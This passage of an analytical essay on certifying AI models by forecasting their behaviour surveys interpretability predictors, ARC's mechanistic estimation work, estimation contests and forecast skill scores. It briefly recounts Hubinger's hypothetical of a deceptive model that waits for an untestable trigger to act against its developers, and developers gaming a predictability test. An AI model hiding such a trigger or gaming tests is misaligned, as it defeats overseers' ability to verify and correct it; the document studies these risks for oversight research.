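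Li and colleagues also tested a cheap predictor that used only each model's training settings, namely its number of layers, heads per layer and weight decay. They scored the methods on models that had not been used to fit them, with the same ranking measure as before:

| Basis for the prediction | New models, familiar settings | New models, new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |
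| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics on attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |

When the new models had the same mix of settings as the old ones, those settings predicted behaviour better than the models' internals did. Part of the reason is that one-layer models, a third of the total, never learned the nesting rule, so the number of layers was enough to predict what they would do. When Li and colleagues held out every model with a particular combination of depth and weight decay, predictions from settings were little better than guessing, while the internals still gave useful predictions. A developer that has changed its training recipe is in a similar position, because it can no longer rely on the record of earlier models. The evidence comes from only six combinations of settings, with 30 models each.

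The general statistics included the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the end of the string. They were unrelated to nesting but predicted the rule at least as well as the hierarchical heads did. The advantage over training settings therefore came from access to the internals, and the researchers' idea of what a nesting rule should look like inside a model did not improve the score.

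### A predictor that is not a cause

One would expect hierarchical heads to help a model apply the nesting rule. Li and colleagues tested this by ablation (disabling a component to see what changes). They forced every head to spread its attention evenly, so no head could pick out particular positions.

The result depended on the type of hierarchical head. Some models had heads that consistently favoured the positions that break the nesting rule. Disabling attention made these models worse at applying the rule, as expected. A much more common type of head favoured either the positions that break the rule or those that satisfy it, depending on how the string ended. Models that had these heads on the new strings followed the rule more closely once attention was disabled. So the heads were a sign that a model had learned the rule, even though they interfered with applying it. Li and colleagues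 do not know why, but suggest that the heads may be a side effect of learning the rule or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

The same ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average. A researcher who tested only those strings would have concluded that attention patterns hardly mattered, which is false for new strings.

Li and colleagues argue that a prediction can be valuable without identifying a cause, and compare their method to genetics studies that link inherited traits without showing how one leads to the other. This is a reasonable defence of the method as a forecasting tool, but it means that a forecast from internals can be correct without mechanistic understanding. Their predictor works much like a base rate in which the reference class is "models with this kind of head". A forecaster needs many models whose behaviour is already known to find out what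 the head indicates, and no developer trains 270 versions of its largest model.

They found a weaker effect in 79 larger models, with about 19 million parameters each, that turned English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that follows the sentence's structure should move "does" to the front, while one that follows word order will move "doesn't". Of the 59 models with an attention head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary, 76% followed the structure, and these made up 85% of the models that did. The figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models followed the structure, so predicting this for every model would have been right 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for predicting it only for models with such a head. Disabling the heads made almost no difference to the models' behaviour.

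### Estimating an average from structure

Neither of these studies gave the competing methods equal amounts of compute. Equal compute is central to the work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. The obvious method is to run the model on random inputs and count the catastrophic outputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the goal of doing at least as well with the same compute by analysing the model's structure instead.

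ARC illustrates the potential gain with a simplified example. Suppose a program labels an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. Suppose also that someone has studied the model and the program closely enough to know that the conditions are independent, so that one being true makes the others no more likely. The probability of a catastrophe is then:

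10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ inputs to find a single catastrophe. Estimating the three conditions separately would take about a million inputs each, or 3 million in total, which is about 300 billion times fewer. These figures are rough, because a million inputs would produce only one expected occurrence of each condition. Estimating each probability to within about 10% would take closer to 100 million inputs per condition, but the total would still be about 3 billion times smaller than for direct sampling.

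The saving requires the conditions to be independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A forecaster could multiply the three base rates without looking inside the model and get the same answer, but the structural analysis gives a reason to believe that multiplying them is correct. The forecasts described earlier, which use the riskiest queries in a sample, rely instead on a trend continuing.

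### The matching sampling principle

ARC's general claim, called the matching sampling principle, is that for every type of network, there is a method of estimating the network's average output that is at least as accurate as random sampling and takes about as long. The method receives the network's weights and a short explanation of their structure.

In symbols, M_θ is a network with weights θ. It takes an input in two parts, a context c and a random part x, and the aim is to estimate the average output over x for a given c. The explanation is π, and its length can be at most proportional to the number of weights. The estimator G may take as long as running the network on about 1/ε² random inputs, where ε sets the precision. For every θ there must be an explanation π such that, for every ε:

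E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]

E_c and E_x are averages over random contexts and inputs, and Var_x is the variance of the output over x. The left side is the estimator's average squared error, and the right side is the squared error expected from averaging 1/ε² random samples. For example, if ε is 0.01, the estimator must be at least as accurate as averaging 10,000 samples. If the output is 0 or 1 with equal frequency, the variance is 0.25, and the estimator's typical error must be no more than half a percentage point. The condition includes many contexts because, if there were only one average to estimate, an explanation of the network could simply state the answer.

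The estimator must also be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition, but the term means roughly that the estimator works out the average from the network's structure and never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, of which there are about a million, and its structure gives no reason to expect an average other than 0. If it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only those 100 inputs and put the average at about 0.0001, unless the explanation showed why the others should give 1 as well. This requirement rules out every forecast from a base rate.

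The principle is a conjecture that ARC believes but has not proved, and could not prove in full without defining "mechanistic". The argument for it is that an average far from what one would expect by chance must have a cause in the network's structure, which an explanation could describe. ARC gives the example of a logic circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, when a simple analysis predicts 50%. Detecting the difference takes about 10,000 samples. One possible cause is that only the first ten bits matter and that, by luck, 49% of their 1,024 combinations give 1. Given an explanation that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, the estimator can get the exact answer by checking all 1,024 combinations.

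ARC aims only to match sampling in general because some computations have so little structure that no method could do much better. It expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

An explanation has to be findable to be useful. Someone could in theory scramble a network's weights so that nobody could work out its structure from them, even though its behaviour stayed the same. ARC plans to avoid this problem by recording the structure as it forms during training, which it conjectures would take at most about as much compute as the training itself. The explanation could be as large as the network and need not make sense to a person, so a developer could use it to forecast its model's behaviour accurately without anyone on its staff understanding the model.

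### Rare outputs in small transformers

In an early test of these ideas, a form of sampling performed best. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate how often small transformers with one, two or four layers would choose a particular next token. The inputs were random strings of eight kinds, such as English words or fragments of Python code. For each model and kind of input, the researchers chose 256 tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found these probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, too few for most of the tokens to appear even once in ordinary sampling.

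Wu and Hilton compared two approaches. One of them, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution, under which the model outputs the rare token much more often, and then corrects for the change. An input that is 10,000 times as likely under the new distribution counts as one ten-thousandth of an occurrence. They found suitable inputs using gradients, which show how changing each input token would affect the model's score for the rare token.

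The other approach, activation extrapolation, runs the model on ordinary random inputs and records the activations just before the output. Its better version splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 sets of activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, which is enough to estimate very small probabilities if the parts are independent. A simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the rare token's score and the highest score.

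Both importance sampling methods beat activation extrapolation on average. Of the two activation extrapolation methods, the version that split the activations beat the version that used a bell curve, which was barely better than giving every token the same best estimate. Ordinary sampling could do no better than that single estimate here. The importance sampling method that treated each input token separately did better on the smaller models, while the one that allowed for interactions between tokens did better on the larger ones.

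Importance sampling uses a model's internals to search for inputs that produce a rare output, but it still estimates that output's probability from observed outputs, so it isn't mechanistic in ARC's sense. It also fails if nobody can find such an input. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function designed so that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output. Treating the model's outputs as random would still give a good estimate of each one's probability. Their experiments included no case this difficult, which favoured importance sampling.

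The setting was also easier than real forecasting in other ways. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which a developer would not have. They chose every input token independently, which rules out ordinary sentences. Each behaviour was also a single token, whereas the failures developers worry about usually take many, as when a model forms a plan and carries it out.

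### Wide networks with random weights

In 2026, ARC reported a mechanistic method that estimates a network's average output more efficiently than sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents the algorithms and proofs, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* summarises the results. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which every unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and, in this case, replaces negative results with zero. The networks had random weights, as they would before training, and their inputs followed a bell curve.

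The average output of a single unit can sometimes be calculated without running the model. If the weighted sum of the unit's inputs follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the unit replaces negative values with zero, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average from 10,000 sampled inputs would give a typical error of about 0.006.

Later layers are harder because the outputs no longer follow a bell curve and the units are correlated. ARC's algorithm describes each layer by its cumulants, statistics that begin with means, variances and covariances and continue with more complex relationships between units. It approximates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. Using more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes more compute.

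For a network with n units in each layer and a fixed number of layers, the theoretical comparison is as follows, leaving out constant factors:

| Method | Mean squared error | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | ε² | n²/ε² |
| ARC's best algorithm | at most ε² | at most n/ε² |

The algorithm reaches the same accuracy with about n times less compute than sampling if the network is wide enough and the required precision is high enough. The theory doesn't specify how wide the network must be, so ARC also ran experiments. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, its best algorithms were more accurate than sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute. In some cases they needed less than a hundredth of the compute for the same mean squared error. Because sampling's squared error is inversely proportional to compute, its typical error in those cases would have been about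 ten times as large with the same compute.

The advantage was greater for rare events. With the compute needed to draw a million samples, the algorithm could sometimes estimate a probability of one in 100 million to within 30%, whereas the samples themselves would most likely not include the event.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. But the algorithms often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC had not seriously tried to optimise them for the hardware. They also become less efficient as the number of layers grows, and matching sampling remains an open problem for networks whose depth grows with their width.

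### From random networks to trained ones

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has none of the behaviour a regulator would ask about. The networks in ARC's main experiment were also tiny, with about 330,000 weights. Chinchilla, a model from 2022, has about 200,000 times as many.

Training is a bigger problem than size. The algorithm works because random weights make each layer's activity close to a bell curve, which lets it track only the simplest departures from that curve. Training can make particular complex relationships important, and the algorithm would miss them. ARC hopes to supply an explanation of which relationships to track and to update it at each step of training, but it has no working method for doing so. By late 2025 it had made partial progress on two-layer networks with only one trained layer. ARC has since acknowledged that it does not fully understand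 any non-trivial case of finding structure and using it in an estimate.

The most capable models available are transformers, and ARC has not yet extended the result for random MLPs to them. It would also have to replace the inputs drawn from a bell curve with the requests people actually send. Analysing a model's weights cannot show how often users ask for help with homework rather than relationships, so ARC accepts that this part of the estimate must come from samples.

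## What a compute cap rewards

ARC compares its methods with sampling that uses the same amount of compute. A prediction evaluation could also cap the compute a forecaster may use to produce its predictions. Chan hoped that such limits would make forecasters rely on insight, such as a scientific theory they have developed.

The argument for a cap is that the most obvious ways to predict a model without understanding it take a lot of compute. A developer could secretly run the hidden tests, or train a similar model and run them on that. If a cap makes both impossible, the forecaster needs compressed knowledge that it can apply quickly. But compressed knowledge isn't always understanding. Babylonian astronomers didn't know what caused eclipses, but they predicted them from an 18-year cycle in their records, which took much less work than calculating the orbits of the Earth and Moon would have.

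### Preparation, notes and queries

Whether a compute cap favours understanding depends on which stages of forecasting it covers. Preparation compute is what a forecaster uses to build a predictor before it knows the test items. The forecaster then keeps some notes, such as a table of refusal rates or the constants in a formula, and a regulator could limit their size as well. Query compute is what the forecaster uses to answer one test item once the predictor exists.

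Running a language model takes far more computation than predicting its loss with a scaling law. For each token it reads, a typical model uses every parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 7 × 10¹³ operations to read a 500-token prompt (2 × 70 billion × 500), and more to write an answer. The loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues needs two powers, two divisions and two additions, which come to a few dozen basic operations, less than a trillionth as many.

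The table gives rough compute figures for a model of this size, trained like Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. The small imitator is a hypothetical 100-million-parameter model trained on 2 billion tokens to copy the large model's answers. Counterfactual simulation is Huang and colleagues' method, here with ten comparison prompts.

| Predictor | Preparation (operations) | Notes | One query (operations) |
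|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate by category | 7 × 10¹⁵ for 100 past prompts | One number per category | One lookup |
| Scaling law from small models | 6 × 10²¹ | About ten constants | A few dozen |
| Small imitator | 10¹⁸ | 100 million numbers | 10¹¹ |
| Running the model itself | None | The model's weights | 7 × 10¹³ |
| Counterfactual simulation | More than 10¹⁸ | The weights, and where they store each variable | 8 × 10¹⁴ |

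Suppose a regulator caps each query at 10¹² operations, too few to run the model even once. Every fitted formula and the small imitator would still be far below the cap. Probes and counterfactual simulation would exceed it, because both start by running the model on the test prompt. A forecaster could still analyse the weights directly, but a single pass with one operation per weight takes 7 × 10¹⁰ operations, so the cap allows only about 14 passes per query. The cap would exclude most methods that use a model's internals but none that use a tally or a fitted curve.

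Raising the cap to 10¹⁵ operations would allow counterfactual simulation, but it would also let the forecaster run the model on the test prompt about 14 times. The regulator would have to prevent that another way, such as by monitoring the forecaster's use of the model. A time limit has the same drawback as a tight compute cap, because a forecaster can look up a refusal rate in seconds but may need weeks to trace a mechanism.

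Chan raises the possibility of asking for separate predictions at different amounts of compute. This would at least show the regulator how quickly a forecaster's accuracy improves as the cap rises. If the predictions made with a few dozen operations are as good as those made with 10¹⁵, the extra analysis has not improved the forecast.

### What a cheap answer costs to prepare

A regulator could also count preparation towards the cap. The scaling law in the table assumes a set of small models trained with 1% of the target's compute, about the share that Bhagia and colleagues used for their ladder. For a model like Chinchilla, that much compute could run the finished model on more than 80 million prompts. A cap low enough to stop a forecaster from running 1,000 test items would also stop it from training the ladder.

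The small models can cost more than a first attempt suggests. In a later paper than the one on irregular tests, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, examined why scaling laws fitted to very small models had been so unreliable. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. At each size they tried many configurations, meaning combinations of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which a developer chooses before training). They then compared the laws they would have found with different amounts of tuning:

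| Configurations tried at each size | Resulting scaling law |
|---|---|
| 4 | Not visible |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate reliably |
| 64 | Visible, but extrapolates poorly |
| 256 | Accurate |

A scaling law describes the best loss a model of each size can reach, and small models rarely get close to it with randomly chosen settings. Only 7.9% of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With four random tries, the chance that at least one comes that close is about 28% for the smaller model and 73% for the larger. A badly tuned small model has a higher loss than its size would explain, which distorts the curve.

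Other choices mattered less. Lourie and colleagues counted parameters in six different ways and got a reasonable scaling law each time. Reducing the learning rate towards the end of training cut the error on the test model by 98%, but a rough law was visible even without this step.

Thorough tuning takes relatively little compute at these sizes. If data grows in proportion to parameters, the compute for one run grows with the square of the model's size, so one billion-parameter run uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million parameters. By the same rule, 256 runs at each of four sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters would use about a third of the compute of one billion-parameter run, and four runs at each size would use about 0.5% of it. Under a preparation cap between these two figures, one forecaster could end up with an accurate law and another with nothing to fit, depending on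 how cleverly each had planned its runs, and neither would need to know anything about how the models work.

More preparation improves the curve, but even the well-tuned laws were reliable only fairly close to the data. Lourie and colleagues fitted several independent laws, each from 128 runs. The laws agreed near the sizes used in the fit but gave very different values for the loss that no model can beat (E in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues). The uncertainty about E affected a comparison of two transformer designs that differ in where they place the layers that keep activations to a steady scale. Which design eventually did better on the extrapolated curves depended on whether each had its own E or both shared the same one.

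A cap on preparation would therefore handicap scaling laws, but it would probably handicap the study of internals more. ARC expects that explaining a network will take up to about as much compute as training it, which is about 100 times as much as a ladder takes. ARC considers this a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe, and it may be right. The plain tally of past behaviour would be least affected, because Chan's procedure gives the forecaster the initial test results, so the forecaster uses no compute to get them.

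A regulator would also find it hard to decide which preparation counts toward the cap. Developers often train small models to plan a large one, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. If past work is exempt, none of the compute behind a developer's scaling law counts toward the cap, while an outside forecaster has to count all the compute used to produce one. Including past work would require the regulator to audit years of experiments, some of which the developer ran for other reasons.

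### Notes that contain the answers

Notes can also save a forecaster from doing any work at query time. ARC found this problem in its first definition of the matching sampling principle, its conjecture that structural analysis can match sampling. The estimator had to find only a single average, and the definition did not limit how hard the explanation could be to find. The explanation could therefore be just the correct average, which the estimator could copy out to meet the limits on time and error without analysing the network.

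ARC's fix was to test the estimator on randomly drawn contexts. ARC reasons that anyone who understands a network's structure should be able to answer many kinds of questions about it, as long as nobody picked the questions to be unusually hard.

The repair works because there are usually far too many possible questions to list. Suppose the notes for a 70-billion-parameter model may contain 70 billion numbers, and each context is a prompt. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token prompts, so the notes could hold an answer for every one. It allows 125 trillion three-token prompts, and the notes could cover only about one in 1,800 of them. For prompts of ordinary length, the share is almost zero. A regulator can get the same protection by writing or sampling the test items after the forecaster submits its notes.

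However, drawing questions at random helps a forecaster who uses statistical summaries, because a base rate is most reliable when new items come from the same source as the old ones. Suppose a model's chance of refusing varies across burglary requests, with an average of 95% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A forecaster who stores only the average and predicts 95% for every request will have a mean squared error of 0.0025 against the requests' true chances. Running the model n times on each request and using the share of refusals as the estimate gives an error of 0.045/n. The stored average is therefore as accurate as running the model 18 times on every request.

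ARC's condition has to hold at every level of precision, so the stored base rate would eventually fail. But the time allowed rises with the required precision, and the estimator could use that time to run the model. An estimator that used the base rate at low precision and sampling at high precision would meet the conditions on time and error. Only ARC's further, informal requirement that the estimator be mechanistic rules this out.

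A regulator who sees only the forecasts would find it even harder to tell the difference. In the burglary example, always predicting 95% gives an expected Brier score of 0.0475. A forecaster who knew each request's exact chance of refusal would score 0.045, which is hardly better. The regulator would have to inspect the notes, which may be unreadable. ARC's estimator does not have to check that its explanations are true. ARC considered requiring this, but it would mean multiplying the permitted running time by the size of the network, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible.

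### Whether accurate forecasts require understanding

These problems matter less if sufficiently accurate forecasts require understanding. Alex Turner and Evan Hubinger argued about this in 2023, after Turner proposed his test of next-token probabilities.

Hubinger thought a forecaster could do well without learning anything relevant. Language models learn to predict text from the web, so the forecaster could study web text and practise guessing the next word, or train a similar model and see what it did. Turner agreed that the statistics of the training text would help somewhat, but he expected the remaining errors to be too large. He argued that a forecaster would have to represent the model's internal computation, at least implicitly, to meet a strict enough limit on error. Training a similar model would break his rule against help from AI systems that the developer can't predict. He conceded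 that this rule needed more work, because a developer might understand several small systems separately but not understand what they do together.

Nguyen's n-gram results fit both positions so far, since counting word sequences worked quite well on a tiny model but more context soon added little. Turner's argument requires a point beyond which better statistics can't reduce the remaining errors, and nobody has shown where that point would be.

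Hubinger's other objection was that success on available prompts might not carry over to the cases that matter most. He imagined a superintelligent model that predicts text well only because doing so serves some goal of its own. A forecaster could treat it as a nearly perfect predictor of web text and be right on every prompt in the test, but the forecasts would fail once the model saw a good opportunity to act against its developers. Testers may be unable to include that situation. For example, the model might wait for a prompt containing the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. Nobody has factored it, so no tester could write that prompt.

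Turner doubted that training would produce a model with such a trigger. He also thought exact token probabilities would reveal something about the system that produced them, even if it was pretending, though he was very unsure how much. A few hundred prompts might not be enough to tell one possible algorithm from another. His claim was about the models he expected developers to build, with each generation predicted before the next, not the worst model that could exist. Hubinger replied that without strong evidence for this expectation, nobody could use the test to certify a model as safe, and Turner agreed.

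The evidence favours Hubinger on whether accurate predictions carry over to new kinds of input, and it does not depend on a model being deceptive. A forecaster who assumed that all of Li and colleagues' small transformers followed the nesting rule would have been almost perfect on familiar strings, but wrong about many of the models on the new kind. GPT-4o's misaligned answers after a mention of a fishing trip are an example closer to real use. These examples don't show that Turner's stricter test would fail in the same way, because it requires a whole set of probabilities for each prompt. Two models with different internal rules might differ slightly in those probabilities even where their answers agree.

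A compute cap has little bearing on this part of the dispute. It can stop a forecaster from training a large imitator, but using less compute doesn't make a forecast that is accurate only on familiar prompts any more likely to be accurate on unfamiliar ones.

Developers might also change the model instead of learning to predict it. Turner saw it as a benefit that his test would encourage predictable models. A reader replied that a developer could add a training term that pushes the model towards simple two-word statistics, then pass the test by looking up those statistics in a table. The term could instead push the model towards the outputs of a toy model that the developer understood. Either would make the real model somewhat worse, but the developer could adjust the term's strength until the model only just passed. The developer would then pass without understanding the real model any better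 than before.

A tight compute cap makes this tactic more attractive, because a table lookup fits under any cap. The tactic isn't always harmful, since a model that reliably follows a simple rule in every situation is easier to oversee, whatever its developer knows about its internals. It becomes dangerous when the model follows the rule only on prompts that resemble tests.

### A contest with a cap on operations

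ARC is running a contest that gives some practical evidence of what people do under a compute cap. Its partner is AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine learning competitions. Contestants submit a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates the average output of each unit in the last layer. The contest counts and caps the program's arithmetic operations, so faster hardware gives no advantage. It doesn't limit calculations done in advance, so programs can include precomputed tables. The final ranking uses new networks, which is ARC's way of stopping programs from relying on stored answers.

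According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the networks in the first phase had 32 layers of 256 units, and the budget was 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations per network. Running a network once takes about 4.2 million operations, so the budget allows around 65,000 runs. Contestants may use sampling, analysis of the weights or both. ARC strongly expects the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

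Most of the methods that contestants published after the first phase ended on 31 July 2026 don't match that expectation. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes running every network on the same evenly spread set of inputs. The entry scored 4.2 times better than ordinary random sampling, partly because the contest rewards programs that leave some of their budget unused. A second contestant reports in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* that, at this width, improving the choice of samples worked better than improving the analytic method.

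Other contestants combined the approaches. The entry in *Phase 1 Write Up* runs between 6,000 and 8,600 samples through each network and also estimates the averages at layer 22 with a version of ARC's analytic method. It uses the difference between the two estimates at that layer to correct the sampled result at the end. Placing the correction deeper in the network removes more random error, but the analytic estimate also becomes more biased with depth, so the contestant had to choose a layer that balanced the two.

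These are contestants' own accounts, and they may not represent the best entries. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites one contestant who looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all undocumented. People competing for the best-score prize had a reason to keep their methods secret. The second phase uses wider and shallower networks, with 16 layers of 1,024 units. This should suit ARC's methods better, because those methods gain accuracy with width and lose it with depth. Entries close on 17 October 2026, so there is no final ranking yet.

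So far, the cap has rewarded efficient algorithms of every kind, including one whose inputs don't depend on the network. One would expect this from a rule that only counts operations. Random networks have no learned structure to discover, so the contest can't show how much it would help to understand a trained model under the same rule.

### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), by Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, comes closer to a prediction evaluation. Contestants predict whether a trained language model that has solved a mathematics problem will still succeed when the problem changes. The models come from the top entries in the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a competition for AI systems.

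One of the problems gives the side lengths of a triangle and asks for the length of a line segment. The organisers write a short program that calculates the correct answer for other side lengths, so they can generate as many variants as they like. If the model fails on most variants of a given type, its success counts as fragile, and otherwise as robust. They leave out unclear cases. They plan to use 150 problems for training and 30 hidden ones for testing, with at least eight models, or about 1,200 training items and 240 test items.

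The compute limits are generous. A submitted program can use eight GPUs (the chips that run most AI models) for an hour per problem, on a server with no internet connection. Teams can also request up to 10,000 GPU-hours to develop their methods, about 40 times the 240 GPU-hours allowed for the 30 hidden problems. They may use weights and activations, as well as token probabilities and any other black-box statistics.

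Štefánik and colleagues tested two baseline methods on a sample of the data, using an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A probe on the model's activations at the last token of the problem was right 58% of the time (±7.5 points), and a classifier based on signs of the model's confidence while it wrote out its reasoning was right 69% of the time (±10.1 points). The ranges overlap, so the sample doesn't show that the classifier is more accurate than the probe, but it does show that a method can beat guessing without identifying the steps in the model's reasoning.

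None of the organisers' three planned baselines is a plain base rate. A contestant could use the training items to count how often each model fails on each type of change. If some models are much more fragile than others, these counts alone could beat 50%. However, teams may not add their own labelled examples of the types of change used in the final validation set.

The budget also allows experiments on the model's behaviour. A program could write its own variants of a hidden problem, run the model on them many times, and check whether it still answers well. The rules published in May 2026 do not explicitly ban this, and the organisers planned to release code that generates variants without the hand-written programs. Štefánik and colleagues expect behaviour on the original problem to be insufficient for prediction in most cases. They call this an assumption and add that disproving it would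 be useful to people who deploy models.

A winning entry would therefore need a closer look before anyone credited its success to understanding. The 240 test items are also not fully independent. If all the models tended to be fragile on the same problems, the items would give little more information than 30 independent ones, and a score of 69% would have a standard error of about 8 points. Results are not yet available. The website of the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* gives 25 October 2026 as the deadline for entries, and the organisers' paper schedules the final leaderboard for 1 December.

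### Other ways to limit a forecaster

Limiting the size of the notes favours statistics even more than a compute cap does, although it sounds like a direct test of compressed knowledge. The five constants of a loss formula fit in 20 bytes, and refusal rates for 20 categories fit in 80. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and ARC allows an explanation to be as large as the weights. A size limit would exclude long lists of answers and large n-gram tables, but it would also exclude a detailed account of the model's mechanisms well before it excluded a fitted curve.

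Disclosing the items late is easy for the regulator and prevents several kinds of cheating. A forecaster who has already submitted a finished program can't look up prepared answers, run near-copies of the items or retrain the model to suit them. Both contests work this way. Late disclosure doesn't affect general rules, whether they come from a mechanism or a tally. It also requires the forecaster to write its knowledge as a program, which is easy to do with a formula but difficult with a researcher's judgement about an unfamiliar prompt.

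Statistical prediction is harder when the new items come from different conditions than the old ones. The best evidence for this limit comes from the experiments on internals, where new conditions usually worsened predictions from training settings or the model's confidence more than predictions from attention patterns or counterfactual simulation. But Smolin and Wilder's two-constant formula predicted capable models' decisions well even when both the subject and the framing changed, so a statistical rule can still work in new conditions.

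The regulator also has to choose shifts that test the right knowledge. Chan points out that a good forecast depends on understanding both the model and the evaluation, since results can be very sensitive to details of the set-up. The shift also can't be so large that nobody could predict the results, because Chan's condition is that a well-understood model should remain predictable.

Turner suggested a limit that targets the model's internals more directly. The regulator would ask what the model will do after someone edits its activations, for example by disabling an attention head, copying in activations from another prompt or adding a fixed set of numbers to a layer. Statistics of web text would not be enough to answer this, because no text records how the edited model behaves. A correct account of the mechanism should imply an answer, at least for edits to the parts it covers.

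A developer could still use statistical shortcuts. It could make thousands of edits in advance and count their effects, unless the regulator restricted its access to the model early enough. Many edits probably change very little, and for those "no change" is an accurate forecast that takes no analysis. For example, disabling attention in Li and colleagues' models hardly affected the models' accuracy on familiar strings. The regulator would need edits with varied effects, and would have to test edits on the model first to find them. A high score would be evidence that the developer understands the mechanism. But users never make such edits, so the regulator would still need separate evidence about how the unedited model behaves in use.

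## Subtracting what the cheap predictors already explain

Limits on compute, notes or access can't stop forecasters from using statistics in a prediction evaluation. A regulator might instead let them use any method, then subtract the score a cheap predictor would get on the same items, so that forecasters get credit only for improving on that baseline.

### Credit depends on the baseline

The usual way to make this comparison is a skill score:

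skill = 1 − (forecaster's error / baseline's error)

The error can be an average Brier score or log score. A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, one who matches the baseline has 0, and one who does worse has a negative skill. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* describes skill as a share of the total possible gain in accuracy, so a skill of 0.25 means the forecaster removed a quarter of the baseline's error.

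Suppose a hidden test has equal numbers of two kinds of item. The correct forecast is "yes" for 95% of one kind and 65% of the other, or 80% overall. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.12.

| Baseline | Baseline's Brier score | Forecaster's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip (50% for every item) | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Overall rate (80% for every item) | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Category rates (95% or 65%) | 0.1375 | 0.13 |

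The forecasts are the same in all three rows. Measured against a coin flip, the forecaster has a skill of 0.52, which means it removed more than half of the error. Predicting only the two category rates would give a skill of 0.45 by the same standard, so most of the 0.52 could come from those rates, which anyone can get by counting.

Weather forecasters face the same choice of baseline. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, a guide from an Australian weather and climate research centre, defines skill as accuracy relative to an unskilled forecast, such as chance, persistence or climatology. Persistence means predicting no change, as a developer does when it copies the previous version's rates. Climatology is a base rate, the long-run frequency of the weather in a place. Chan's control group would be a human baseline of the same kind.

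### Skill that comes from the climate

Hamill and Juras (2006) showed in *Measuring forecast skill* that the wrong baseline can easily make forecasts with no skill look skilful. They imagined a planet with two small islands where nobody can forecast the weather beyond its long-run pattern. The daily maximum temperature averages α on one island and −α on the other, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. They simulated 40,000 days for each value of α, drew each island's forecasts at random from its own long-run pattern, and scored them on whether the temperature would exceed zero.

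These forecasts should have no skill, but the conventional calculation pools the islands and uses their joint rate of 50% as the baseline. If α is 1, the temperature exceeds zero on 84% of days on one island and 16% on the other, and the calculated skill is about 0.46. If α is 2, the calculated skill rises to about 0.91 because the islands differ more. A prediction evaluation that mixes burglary requests with medical questions can overstate a forecaster's skill in the same way.

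The effect can be large with real forecasts too. Hamill and Juras scored 25 years of January and February forecasts of whether parts of the United States would get more than 5 mm of rain in a day. They used the equitable threat score, which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for a random one. Pooling all locations gave a score of about 0.415. When they sorted the locations into six groups by how often it rained, scored each group separately and averaged the results, they got about 0.28.

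Pooling also gives more weight to the categories with the most uncertain outcomes. In the example with two kinds of item, the 65% items account for 83% of the baseline's error. A forecaster with a pooled skill of 0.13 could have a skill of 0.15 on those items and 0 on the 95% items, an average of 0.08, or 0 on the 65% items and 0.74 on the 95% items, an average of 0.37. A regulator worried about rare exceptions to a reliable behaviour would much prefer the second forecaster, who can predict which of the 95% items will be exceptions.

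Hamill and Juras recommend scoring each group separately where there is enough data, and using a weighted average of the groups' skill scores if a single number is needed. They caution that outliers can distort this average when the groups are small.

Hamill and Juras also prefer to calculate the baseline from independent data. A rate calculated from the test items themselves fits those items too well. With ten items in each category, its expected Brier score is 10% lower than that of the true rate, so a forecaster who knew every true rate would appear to have a skill of about −0.11. Finally, they suggest scoring the baseline as if it were a forecaster and checking that its skill is zero.

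### Equal scores, different knowledge

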